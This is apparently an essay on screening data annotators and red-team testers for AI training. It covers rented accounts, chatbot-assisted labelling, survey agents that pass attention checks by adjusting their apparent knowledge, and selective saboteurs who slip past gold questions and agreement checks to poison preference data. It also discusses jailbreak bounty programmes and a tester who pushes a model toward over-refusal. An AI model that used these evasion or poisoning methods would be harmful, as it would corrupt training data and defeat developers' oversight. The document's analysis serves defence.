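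Keystroke records might show that a new person had taken over an account, or that a worker was pasting in answers from a chatbot. But a company could look for these signs without keeping enough detail to replay the session. The complaints are allegations, and regulators will have to decide whether a less intrusive check would work as well.

### Country blocks and the people they exclude

A labelling company can also refuse workers from countries where it has found a lot of fraud. Business Insider reports that Scale AI has barred people in some countries from certain projects to reduce cheating. A block is cheap and quick to set up, and it may stop a wave of careless or duplicate accounts before the company has a better check. But it also excludes honest workers because of where they live, and they cannot get past it by proving who they are.

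Blocks also tend to exclude honest people while letting dishonest ones in. Suppose 1,000 people in a blocked country want to work on a project, and 50 of them are willing to lie about where they are. The other 950 give up. If 40 of the 50 get in through accounts registered elsewhere, the block has excluded 950 honest people and only 10 dishonest ones. The company may believe it no longer has any workers in the country, when it has 40 it cannot identify.

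Most of those 40 would probably lie only about their location and label honestly. But their labels would appear to come from Canada or Italy, and the developer could not correct for the difference. The developer would also lose the honest workers' knowledge of local languages and customs, which matters if people in the country will use the chatbot.

Kenya has many skilled annotators but few legitimate ways for them to work. Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, ran a large operation there until closing it in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch suggests that this may be why so many of the people offering to work on other people's accounts were Kenyan. They already knew how to do the work, and the account trade let them continue.

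Paying the same rate for the same task everywhere would remove much of the reason to rent a foreign account. Scale AI says its rates reflect location as well as skills and project details, so equalizing pay would mean raising it in poorer countries or lowering it in richer ones. Raising pay might partly pay for itself by reducing fraud, and honest workers would have less reason to hide where they live. Equal pay would not deter saboteurs, who do not depend on the wages.

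## Tests of skill and honesty, and annotators who pass them dishonestly

People using their own accounts can still send false labels, so the argument for gating needs a third premise, that those who are admitted contribute honestly. Labelling companies test annotators before and during the work, but most of the tests measure skill or care, which a dishonest annotator can also have.

### What each test measures

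A good score on an entry test, such as the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, suggests that the applicant can do the work, as long as nobody helped them. Some companies also interview applicants. According to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by the Guardian, applicants to Outlier go through several rounds of AI-run interviews. An interview can test someone's knowledge of chemistry or French, but it gives little evidence of whether they plan to use it honestly.

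Gold questions, whose answers the company already knows, test annotators while they work. Annotators who can't tell them from ordinary tasks have to do every task carefully. A good gold question has a clear answer. For example, it might ask annotators to compare two replies, one of which contains an obvious factual error.

A company can test an annotator without knowing the right answer by showing the same comparison twice, perhaps a week apart, and checking whether the two labels match. This measures consistency, so someone who always picks the longer reply without reading it would pass.

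A company can also give the same comparison to several annotators and record how often each one agrees with the others. This works for questions of taste, but it treats the majority as correct and requires knowing who supplied each label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the preference datasets available for analysis do not reliably include annotators' IDs, so a developer who receives such a dataset may be unable to check its annotators this way.

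A reputation score combines a person's earlier results into a record that can determine what work they get. Scale AI used a simple version. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes lists in which the company marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating".

Online surveys use similar checks. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to deal with inattention and misunderstanding, not people who deliberately adapt to them.

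### Spam in the "Bulba Experts" project

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" project was supposed to provide Google with training data from experts. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT, according to internal documents that the business magazine Inc. obtained and Landymore summarizes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

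Former workers told Inc. that many contributors lacked the advanced degrees the work called for and that nobody checked. One, who had managed a queue of tasks, said that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to their team and that there weren't enough people to track them down. Many spammers still got paid. Some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises where an internet connection comes from.

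Scale AI said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. The Inc. passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) only "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had contaminated Google's data. The documents are therefore good evidence of spam on Scale's platform, but not of damage to a Google model.

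Much of this spam should have been easy to catch. Suppose a company gives each annotator 20 two-choice gold questions and requires 16 correct answers. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, while an honest annotator who gets 5% of tasks wrong has a 99.7% chance. The project seems to have failed mainly because Scale did not check qualifications and had too few people to act on what it found. Using ordinary tests better would probably have removed most of the gibberish, though not necessarily the text written by GPT.

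### Annotators who use chatbots

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media on a later case, in which companies removed several contractors for using AI to do their work of improving OpenAI's models. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

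Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company said that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

A contractor who copies a chatbot's judgment gives the developer the chatbot's preference instead of a person's. On one OpenAI project, contractors rate whether ChatGPT's replies are too flattering. If a contractor asks ChatGPT for the rating, the rating may be skewed by the same tendency to flatter that the project is trying to correct.

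Ordinary checks may even favour this contractor. A capable chatbot will get most gold questions right, and two contractors who consult the same chatbot will probably agree more often than two who work without one. If enough contractors do this, the chatbot's answer becomes the majority answer, and those who still judge for themselves start to look unreliable.

The best measurements of how well AI passes such checks come from online surveys. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College built an AI agent to answer surveys, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) also reports that the agent adjusted its apparent knowledge to fit the person it was imitating. It named 96% of US state capitals when posing as someone with a postgraduate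 degree, but only 30% when posing as someone who had not finished high school. An employer who looked for suspiciously perfect scores would therefore miss it.

Other researchers think this overstates the danger. In a manuscript that the journal PNAS rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others conflate different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of a detector made by Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. The detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Andrew Gordon, who led the study and is one of Rothschild's co-authors, works for Prolific.

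Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well. All commercial agents with simple instructions failed at least one of these, as did 2.4% of the people. The researchers then surveyed respondents on seven online platforms, where 6% to 41% failed. Some of those who failed may have been real people who looked up or pasted in answers.

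One agent was never caught, but its designer knew the tests and could practise on them. Agents from six designers who had not seen the survey failed every time. The successful agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was too slow and expensive to make money.

This economic protection may not extend to AI training work, which can pay much more. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some assignments. At $50 an hour, 22.5 minutes of work earns almost $19, three times what the agent cost to run. An agent for labelling might cost quite a different amount, but a saboteur could afford to run it at a loss.

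These tests are also designed to catch software that completes a whole survey. Zhang and colleagues warn that the tests may miss a person who uses a chatbot to improve their own answers, which is probably closer to what the contractors were doing.

### Why reviewers struggle to spot AI

Companies disagree about how to find these contractors. Scale AI advised supervisors on the "Bulba Experts" project to use ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. In one of the documents Cox obtained, people who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects are told, "Do not use AI detection tools, or AI yourself," because the tools are unreliable. They are supposed to look at the overall pattern instead, including repetitive wording, certain kinds of punctuation and very fast work.

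People may not be much better at spotting AI-written text. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which they recognized it only about 40% of the time. Signs such as fast work and dashes are also weak evidence, since many people work quickly or use dashes without AI. If the task is only to choose between two replies, the contractor writes nothing for a reviewer to examine.

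The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because contractors could use the explanation to hide better. The survey results support this advice, because the only agent that escaped detection was the one whose designer knew the tests. But under this policy, an honest contractor who is suspected cannot answer the evidence.

### An annotator who lies selectively

Contractors who use chatbots are usually trying to save time. Cox also spoke to someone who had worked on models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times this person chose at random without paying attention. They had felt guilty about the work at first.

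This is a counterexample to the third premise, though it comes from one anonymous person. The worker doubted that the false labels made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably true of one person acting alone, since most of the poisoning experiments needed several per cent of the labels to change a finished model. But other workers may have similar motives. According to Qubit, several of the people in the Guardian's reporting felt shame and guilt about building technology that might make their own skills unnecessary. No test of skill would reveal which of them might act on those feelings.

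A saboteur who always chose the worst answer would fail gold questions quickly. One who lies less often is much harder to catch. Suppose an annotator lies on a random fraction q of tasks and answers the rest correctly. If the company mixes in n gold questions drawn from the same tasks, the chance that the annotator gets at least one wrong is

1 − (1 − q)^n

An annotator who lies on 5% of tasks has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one of 20 gold questions wrong. An honest annotator who makes mistakes on 5% of tasks has the same chance, so a company that dismissed people after one wrong answer would lose most honest annotators with that error rate.

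The company could use the lower pass mark of 16 out of 20. In the table, the liar is assumed to make honest mistakes too, on 5% of the remaining tasks.

| Annotator | Average number wrong out of 20 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with mistakes on 5% of tasks | 1 | 99.7% |
| Lies on 5% of tasks | 2 | 96% |
| Guesses every time | 10 | 0.6% |

More gold questions would help, but they cost money because the company pays for labels it already has. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer from someone who lies on 5% of tasks, the company needs 59 gold questions, or about 12% of a 500-task workload. If the annotator lies on only 1% of tasks, the company needs 299, or about 60% of the workload.

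These calculations assume that saboteurs lie at random. But a saboteur who wants to help one company might lie only about that company's products. If none of the gold questions concerns those products, the chance of detection is zero, however many questions there are. Gold questions probably leave out many important subjects, such as how blunt a chatbot should be about politics, because those subjects have no agreed answer. And if annotators write their own prompts, as in the attack that Rando and Tramèr simulated, the company collecting the feedback has no answers prepared for a saboteur's prompts.

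The other tests don't solve this. A liar with a fixed rule, such as always favouring one company, gives the same answer whenever a question repeats, so repeated questions don't expose them. Their agreement with other annotators also falls only slightly. If honest annotators agree 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, someone who reverses their honest choice on 5% of tasks agrees about 71% of the time. Over 500 comparisons, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

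Gold questions still limit the damage, because saboteurs who lie rarely to avoid detection submit few false labels. In the earlier example of 200 annotators with 500 comparisons each, ten saboteurs who lied every time would falsify 5% of the labels. If they lie on only 5% of their tasks, they submit 250 false labels, or 0.25% of the total. That is probably too few to change a chatbot's general behaviour, but it might be enough to change its answers on a single obscure subject.

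### Reputations earned honestly and then misused

A long record of good work is strong evidence that a worker is not careless, and seems stronger than a short test, because a careless worker would probably have made more mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that the worker is not a patient saboteur, who would have done the same good work while waiting.

The XZ Utils case shows how this can happen in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain in public. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and gradually gained the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024, two of those versions contained a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of affected machines.

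Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most of the affected systems were test versions of Linux, so the code had not yet spread widely. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Freund found the problem by investigating slow logins, not by vetting the software's contributor. A developer who receives false labels may have no such warning sign, since a poisoned model can behave normally until someone uses the trigger. A saboteur can also build a reputation as an annotator more cheaply than Jia Tan did, because labelling companies pay for the honest work. The saboteur could also skip the wait by buying an established account.

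Reputation scores become dangerous if a company checks trusted people less. Suppose it gives new annotators 20 gold questions and trusted ones only two. The chance that someone who lies on 5% of tasks gets at least one wrong falls from 64% to 10%. Trusted annotators may also receive the most sensitive projects, where false labels could do the most harm. A company can reasonably give more difficult work to people with good records, but a good record is not a good reason to stop checking their work.

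### Why most people a test flags may be honest

A company could make its tests stricter to catch selective liars, but it would then accuse more honest people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators are saboteurs, and a test flags 90% of saboteurs and 5% of honest annotators. Although the test seems accurate, it flags nine saboteurs and about 50 honest people, so only about 15% of those it flags are saboteurs.

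The result depends heavily on how common sabotage is:

| Saboteurs per 1,000 annotators | Saboteurs flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The survey tests show the same effect with real error rates. When people took the tests in person, 2.4% were wrongly flagged as AI. If that rate holds online and the tests catch every AI agent, about 96% of those flagged on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where 41% of respondents failed, would be AI. On Prolific, where 6% failed, only about 61% would be. A company with few cheaters should therefore be more cautious about accusing people than a company with many, even if both use the same test.

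A detector can make no errors in a small trial and still raise false alarms in later use. Prolific's detector flagged none of 124 people, but a detector that wrongly flags 2.4% of people would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a group that size. If 1% of survey respondents were AI agents, such a detector would wrongly flag more than twice as many people as the number of agents it caught.

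A second test can help. If the company retests everyone it has flagged, with the same error rates and independent errors, about eight saboteurs and two or three honest people fail both tests. Saboteurs then make up about 77% of those who fail both, compared with 15% of those who failed the first. But errors are often not independent. Someone with unusual opinions may disagree with colleagues on every test, and someone who pastes text for an innocent reason may keep doing so.

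What the company does with a flag therefore matters as much as the test. An honest person loses little if the company sets aside their labels until somebody can review them, but a permanent ban takes away their income. TechRepublic reports that one of Scale AI's lists named people the company had "mistakenly banned".

### Inconsistent annotators are often sincere

Some annotators fail tests because they have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers often treat labels as preferences without checking whether the annotator had one. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions about subjects they have never thought about, and that a small change in wording can change the answer.

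The researchers looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use scores out of 100. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an ordinary greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, someone gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently. In 17% of cases where two prompts meant the same thing, an annotator's scores for them differed by more than 30 points.

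Some of this was probably carelessness, but Ghafouri and colleagues say the contradictions persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. The typical PluriHarms annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than a third of the similar pairs they rated. A strict consistency requirement would therefore exclude many ordinary annotators but admit a liar who followed a simple rule.

Consistency also doesn't show how an annotator understood the question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer honestly and consistently and still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest fixing the question in such cases instead of removing the annotator.

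The table compares how several kinds of annotator would probably do on the three tests.

| Annotator | Gold questions | Repeated questions | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails | Fails | Low |
| Copies a chatbot | Usually passes | Usually passes | Often high |
| Lies about one subject | Passes unless a question covers it | Passes | Slightly low |
| Is honest but has no settled opinion | Usually passes | Often fails | Fairly low |
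| Is honest and holds a minority view | Usually passes | Passes | Low on that subject |

Agreement is more informative when a developer measures it separately for each subject. Suppose a saboteur reverses their honest labels on 25 comparisons about one company, and honest annotators agree on 73% of them. An honest annotator would match a colleague on about 18, while the saboteur would match on about seven, a gap too large to be luck. But someone who sincerely dislikes the company could produce the same result. And if honest annotators are evenly divided on a subject, both they and the saboteur would match a colleague about half the time, so agreement can't distinguish them.

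### Whose opinions a filter removes

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so a filter that keeps only consistent annotators also shifts the data toward stricter judgments.

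This supports the objection that a quality filter can remove opinions as well as errors. A chatbot trained on the filtered data might refuse more requests, even though nobody had decided that it should. Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 has no room to contradict themselves by 15 points, so they look consistent whether or not they have thought carefully.

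Other evidence from the same study weakens the objection. Annotators' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in their consistency, so the filter probably didn't remove one social group or political camp, although it did remove people who were more permissive about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

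Filters based on agreement are more likely to exclude a minority. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, members of the minority agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 20% of the time. A developer who removed everyone with an agreement rate below 50% would remove the whole minority, and the remaining data would look unanimous. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers already filter out or give less weight to items on which annotators disagree strongly, which loses some of the same information.

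To tell whether a filter is removing errors or sincere opinions, a developer needs something to compare the results with. Zhang and colleagues could make this comparison because they had also surveyed people in person, whom they knew to be human. The average rating for how ethical it is to use AI in surveys was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and about 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed the detection tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

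A developer could make a similar comparison by paying a small group of annotators to label some of the same material under supervision, without chatbots. The group would need to include people with a range of views. If filtering moved the main dataset's labels further from this group's, the developer would have good reason to think the filter was discarding honest disagreement.

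## Who may red-team a model and report what they find

The fourth premise in the argument for gating is that turning people away does less harm than it prevents. This premise is hardest to defend for red-team reports. A company that rejects an honest annotator can usually hire another to judge the same answers. But if it rejects someone who knows how to make its model help with a biological weapon, it may not learn about the flaw until somebody exploits it.

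### Why a report needs less trust than a label

A developer can check most red-team reports by running the prompt again, which isn't possible with a preference label. If the harmful answer appears, the flaw is real, even if the tester used a false name or wanted to embarrass the company.

The engineer has to run the prompt because supporting evidence can be fake. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report sent in May 2025 to curl, an open-source tool for transferring data. It included a demonstration of the supposed flaw and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The report attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he had wasted far too much time on it.

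Software can do some of this checking. Stenberg explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that curl runs about 200 automated jobs on each proposed code change, so nobody has to look at a change until it passes. An AI company could check jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, in a similar way by running each one several times in a new chat and having another model sort the answers. This would work well for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which required one prompt that made the model answer five set questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

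### Where rerunning a report is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. When OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it accepted reports of prompt injection, in which an outsider's text hijacks an AI agent working for a user, only if the attack worked at least half the time.

Requiring a minimum success rate saves reviewers from chasing flukes, but a few reruns measure that rate poorly. If the minimum is five successes in ten tries, an attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of meeting it, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of missing it. The minimum also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works only 10% of the time but reaches 50 agents has a 99.5% chance of hijacking at least one of them.

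An honest report can also fail because the company has changed its safeguards since the tester wrote it. Anthropic says the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests to its Claude Fable 5 model may change over time. A tester therefore needs to record when the jailbreak worked and on which version.

To check a biological jailbreak, a reviewer has to produce the harmful answer and decide whether it is correct, because a fluent but wrong answer is much less dangerous. Few people can tell the difference. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) bases rewards partly on how detailed and accurate the answers are, so the company needs reviewers who understand biology and whom it can trust with the material.

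A rerun also doesn't settle how serious a flaw is. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says the curl team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions below "high", though reporters have often claimed much higher severity. Stenberg believes people labelled every report critical because curl's bounty paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw and $500 for a low-severity one.

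For jailbreaks, there is no agreed scale of severity. Anthropic has proposed one for cybersecurity that adds together four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

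A jailbreak gets a zero on the last score if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, so its severity can depend partly on who found it. An engineer can run a prompt to confirm that it works, but can't confirm that the sender has told nobody else.

The hardest report to check is one that says the tester found nothing, because a tester who hides a flaw sends the same report as one who found none. The company could plant a weakness in a test version and see who reports it, but a dishonest tester could report that weakness and still conceal another.

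A better safeguard is to have more testers. Suppose each honest tester has an independent 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. If the gate admits ten testers, there is an 11% chance that they all miss it, but if it admits thirty, the chance is only 0.1%. In practice, testers with similar training probably miss the same things, so a developer gains more from adding people with different backgrounds.

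### Who the AI companies let in

OpenAI began its biology bounties in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. Under its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the company invited testers from a vetted list and also took applications. It wanted people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan.

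The first person to get the model to answer all ten test questions with a single prompt, called a universal jailbreak, would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that September. Testing in the GPT-5.5 round ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

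In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced these separate rounds with a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. People can apply at any time by giving their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Continuous testing should help, because a company can change a model's safeguards at any time.

Anthropic's programme is similar. It accepts applicants through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. In earlier rounds, Anthropic offered up to $15,000, then up to $25,000, for breaking safety systems it had not yet released.

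An applicant's affiliation and track record are evidence of skill, and perhaps of a reputation to lose, but they do not show whether the applicant will report everything they find.

Both companies also restrict what testers may say. In the rounds with published terms, OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may publish anything they submit.

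The companies' more open programmes mostly cover other kinds of flaws.

| Programme | Who may report | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Invited testers and accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set of biosafety questions |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information and ways around account restrictions, but not jailbreaks |
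| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Security researchers | Possible jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards |

According to OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays for reports of attacks that alter accounts or leak data, but asks people to report jailbreaks through the product.

These gates control who gets paid and who has permission to test, but anyone with an ordinary account can look for a jailbreak. Someone planning to misuse one doesn't need to apply to a bounty programme, so selecting testers carefully offers little protection against them.

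### What a dishonest tester could do

Bad-faith testers could do damage in at least four ways, but only one of them resembles anything that companies or open-source projects have documented.

| What the tester does | Status | What a rerun can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Floods reviewers with worthless reports | Floods are documented, but a deliberate attempt to bury a real flaw is hypothetical | That the reports are false, after reviewers have spent time on them |
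| Exaggerates the danger of answers so that the model refuses more requests | Hypothetical | That the answer is real, but not that it is harmful |
| Finds a flaw and keeps it secret | Hypothetical | Nothing, because there is no report |
| Joins to gain access or information | Hypothetical | Nothing about the tester's motives |

A tester working for a rival could make a model refuse more without inventing any answers, by submitting many borderline ones and arguing that each was dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If the company responded to the tester's reports by blocking another 1% of a million harmless daily requests, 10,000 more would fail each day.

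Anthropic's proposed scale offers some protection, because an answer that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools rates zero. Before adopting a fix, a company can also measure how many harmless requests the fix would block.

It is harder to stop a tester from keeping a flaw secret, whether to sell the jailbreak or save it for later. Raising the reward to $50,000 makes reporting more attractive to a tester who wants money, but not to one working for a government that wants the jailbreak for itself. A non-disclosure agreement lets the company sue a tester who talks, if it can find out who did.

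How much an impostor gains by joining depends on the access the company provides. Anthropic gives accepted testers free use of a model with the same safeguards as its latest public one, along with the list of harmful questions and permission to attack the safeguards.

Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking, red-teaming and work on bug bounties until it has better ways to limit these uses to "known good actors". If vetted testers later get access to these abilities, criminals will have a much stronger reason to try to pass the vetting.

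### How worthless reports ended curl's bounty

Open-source software offers better evidence on the burden of accepting reports from everyone. The curl project ran its bug bounty from April 2019 to January 2026, confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025, when many people began asking AI tools to find flaws, the share fell below 5%.

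Stenberg estimated that each report took up 30 minutes to three hours for each of three or four members of curl's seven-person security team. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and most of the team had other jobs. When 15% of reports were valid, the team spent about 10 to 80 hours for each real vulnerability. When 5% were valid, it spent 30 to 240 hours.

The project tried several gates. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans and HackerOne's reputation penalties failed because offenders could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. By the time the project announced the end of the bounty, it had received 20 reports in 2026, including seven within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none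 described a vulnerability.

Stenberg hoped that ending curl's bounty would stop people from sending careless reports. The evidence that money caused the problem is mixed. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no meaningful increase in reports. Someone at Stenberg's talk said that reports to their project had risen by 600%, though it had never offered a bounty. Four days after curl's bounty closed, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested closing it might not make much difference.

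The worthless reports soon disappeared anyway. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that after curl returned to HackerOne in March, 15–16% of reports again described real vulnerabilities, and curl received about twice as many reports as in 2025. Developers on more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better AI tools.

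According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), by October curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and AI had played some part in every one. If the project had permanently banned AI-written reports in response to the 2025 flood, it would now be rejecting nearly all of its good reports. Requiring reporters to demonstrate the flaw would have remained more useful, since AI tools now often produce working demonstrations.

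In March 2026 Google began asking for stronger proof in reports to its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction of the flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). But on October 1 the company stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products until at least early 2027, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

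Google was still offering rewards, while curl had stopped, so money may attract careless reports after all. But the projects also differ in other ways, and Google gave no figures in its statement. Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) notes that Intel has not confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason.

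### Too many good reports

Checking whether reports are true does not help a team that receives too many true ones. In October 2026, curl was getting about ten new reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report still takes at least 1.5 hours of work, ten a day take at least 15 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

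curl responded by sorting reports according to danger instead of restricting who could send them. From October 26, it has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public and keeps only high and critical ones private. Volunteers can then help to check the flaws and the fixes. Attackers also see the flaws slightly earlier, a cost the project accepts for flaws that are "not terrible". There is some risk that a reporter will publish a serious flaw by mistake, but Stenberg says researchers almost never understate severity.

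An AI company could ask the public to help with reports of rude or mildly inaccurate answers, but not with a report of a working biological jailbreak, because anyone who read that report could use the jailbreak.

curl also tested what happens when a project refuses reports altogether. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes the month as an almost immediate relief for the maintainers, who went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it.

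The maintainers expected a backlog when they reopened in August, but they received only seven reports in the first week, one of which described a real, low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

This seems to support the fourth premise, because the closure saved a lot of work and caused no known harm. But the lack of a backlog could mean that people who found flaws in July gave up reporting them. Stenberg said in August that the project did not yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage, although he would be surprised if they had. A month's closure is also less risky for a project that has rarely had serious flaws. In the first five and a half years of its bounty, curl rated only three of 73 confirmed vulnerabilities as high severity and none as critical.

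### The case for choosing testers

A biology bounty has a better reason to be selective than curl did, because a successful report is dangerous. Anyone who receives a working universal jailbreak can use it immediately, while the company may need weeks to build a defence. Each extra tester or reviewer is another person who might leak it. The test questions are also sensitive, because they show what kinds of harmful information the company most wants to protect.

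Selecting testers also makes good use of expert reviewers' time, because a few testers may find most of the flaws. When Stenberg counted 69 payments from curl's bug bounty, five people had earned 44 (64%) of them, and Harry Sintonen alone had earned 25. A company that could identify its five best testers would get most of the benefit while reading far fewer reports.

However, the other 25 payments went to 22 people, none of whom had earned more than two. If curl had accepted reports only from the top five, it might have missed more than a third of the vulnerabilities it paid for. It also could not easily have picked those five in 2019, because they stood out only later, through their work for the bounty.

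Confidentiality is most useful when a flaw is hard to find. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the open-source project HAProxy, argues that keeping a vulnerability secret is pointless if widely available tools can find it, because somebody else may publish it the next day. He has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. But keeping a jailbreak secret could give the company valuable time if it took a specialist months to develop.

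This reasoning supports a temporary ban on publication more than a permanent one. Once a company has fixed a jailbreak, its users have less to fear from publication. The jailbreak might still work on another company's model, which is a reason to tell that company privately. Under a permanent ban, outsiders cannot check whether the fix worked, and other researchers may spend months rediscovering the same problem.

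### The case for letting anyone test

Open testing can also help when a company would rather not know about a flaw or would rather keep it from the public. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research. Terms meant to stop misuse can also apply to researchers who deliberately make a model misbehave, so they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part, which gives testers who want to be invited back a reason not to embarrass it.

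Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. Anyone caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher, so the company could base protection on conduct instead of job titles. For example, it could require researchers to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details private.

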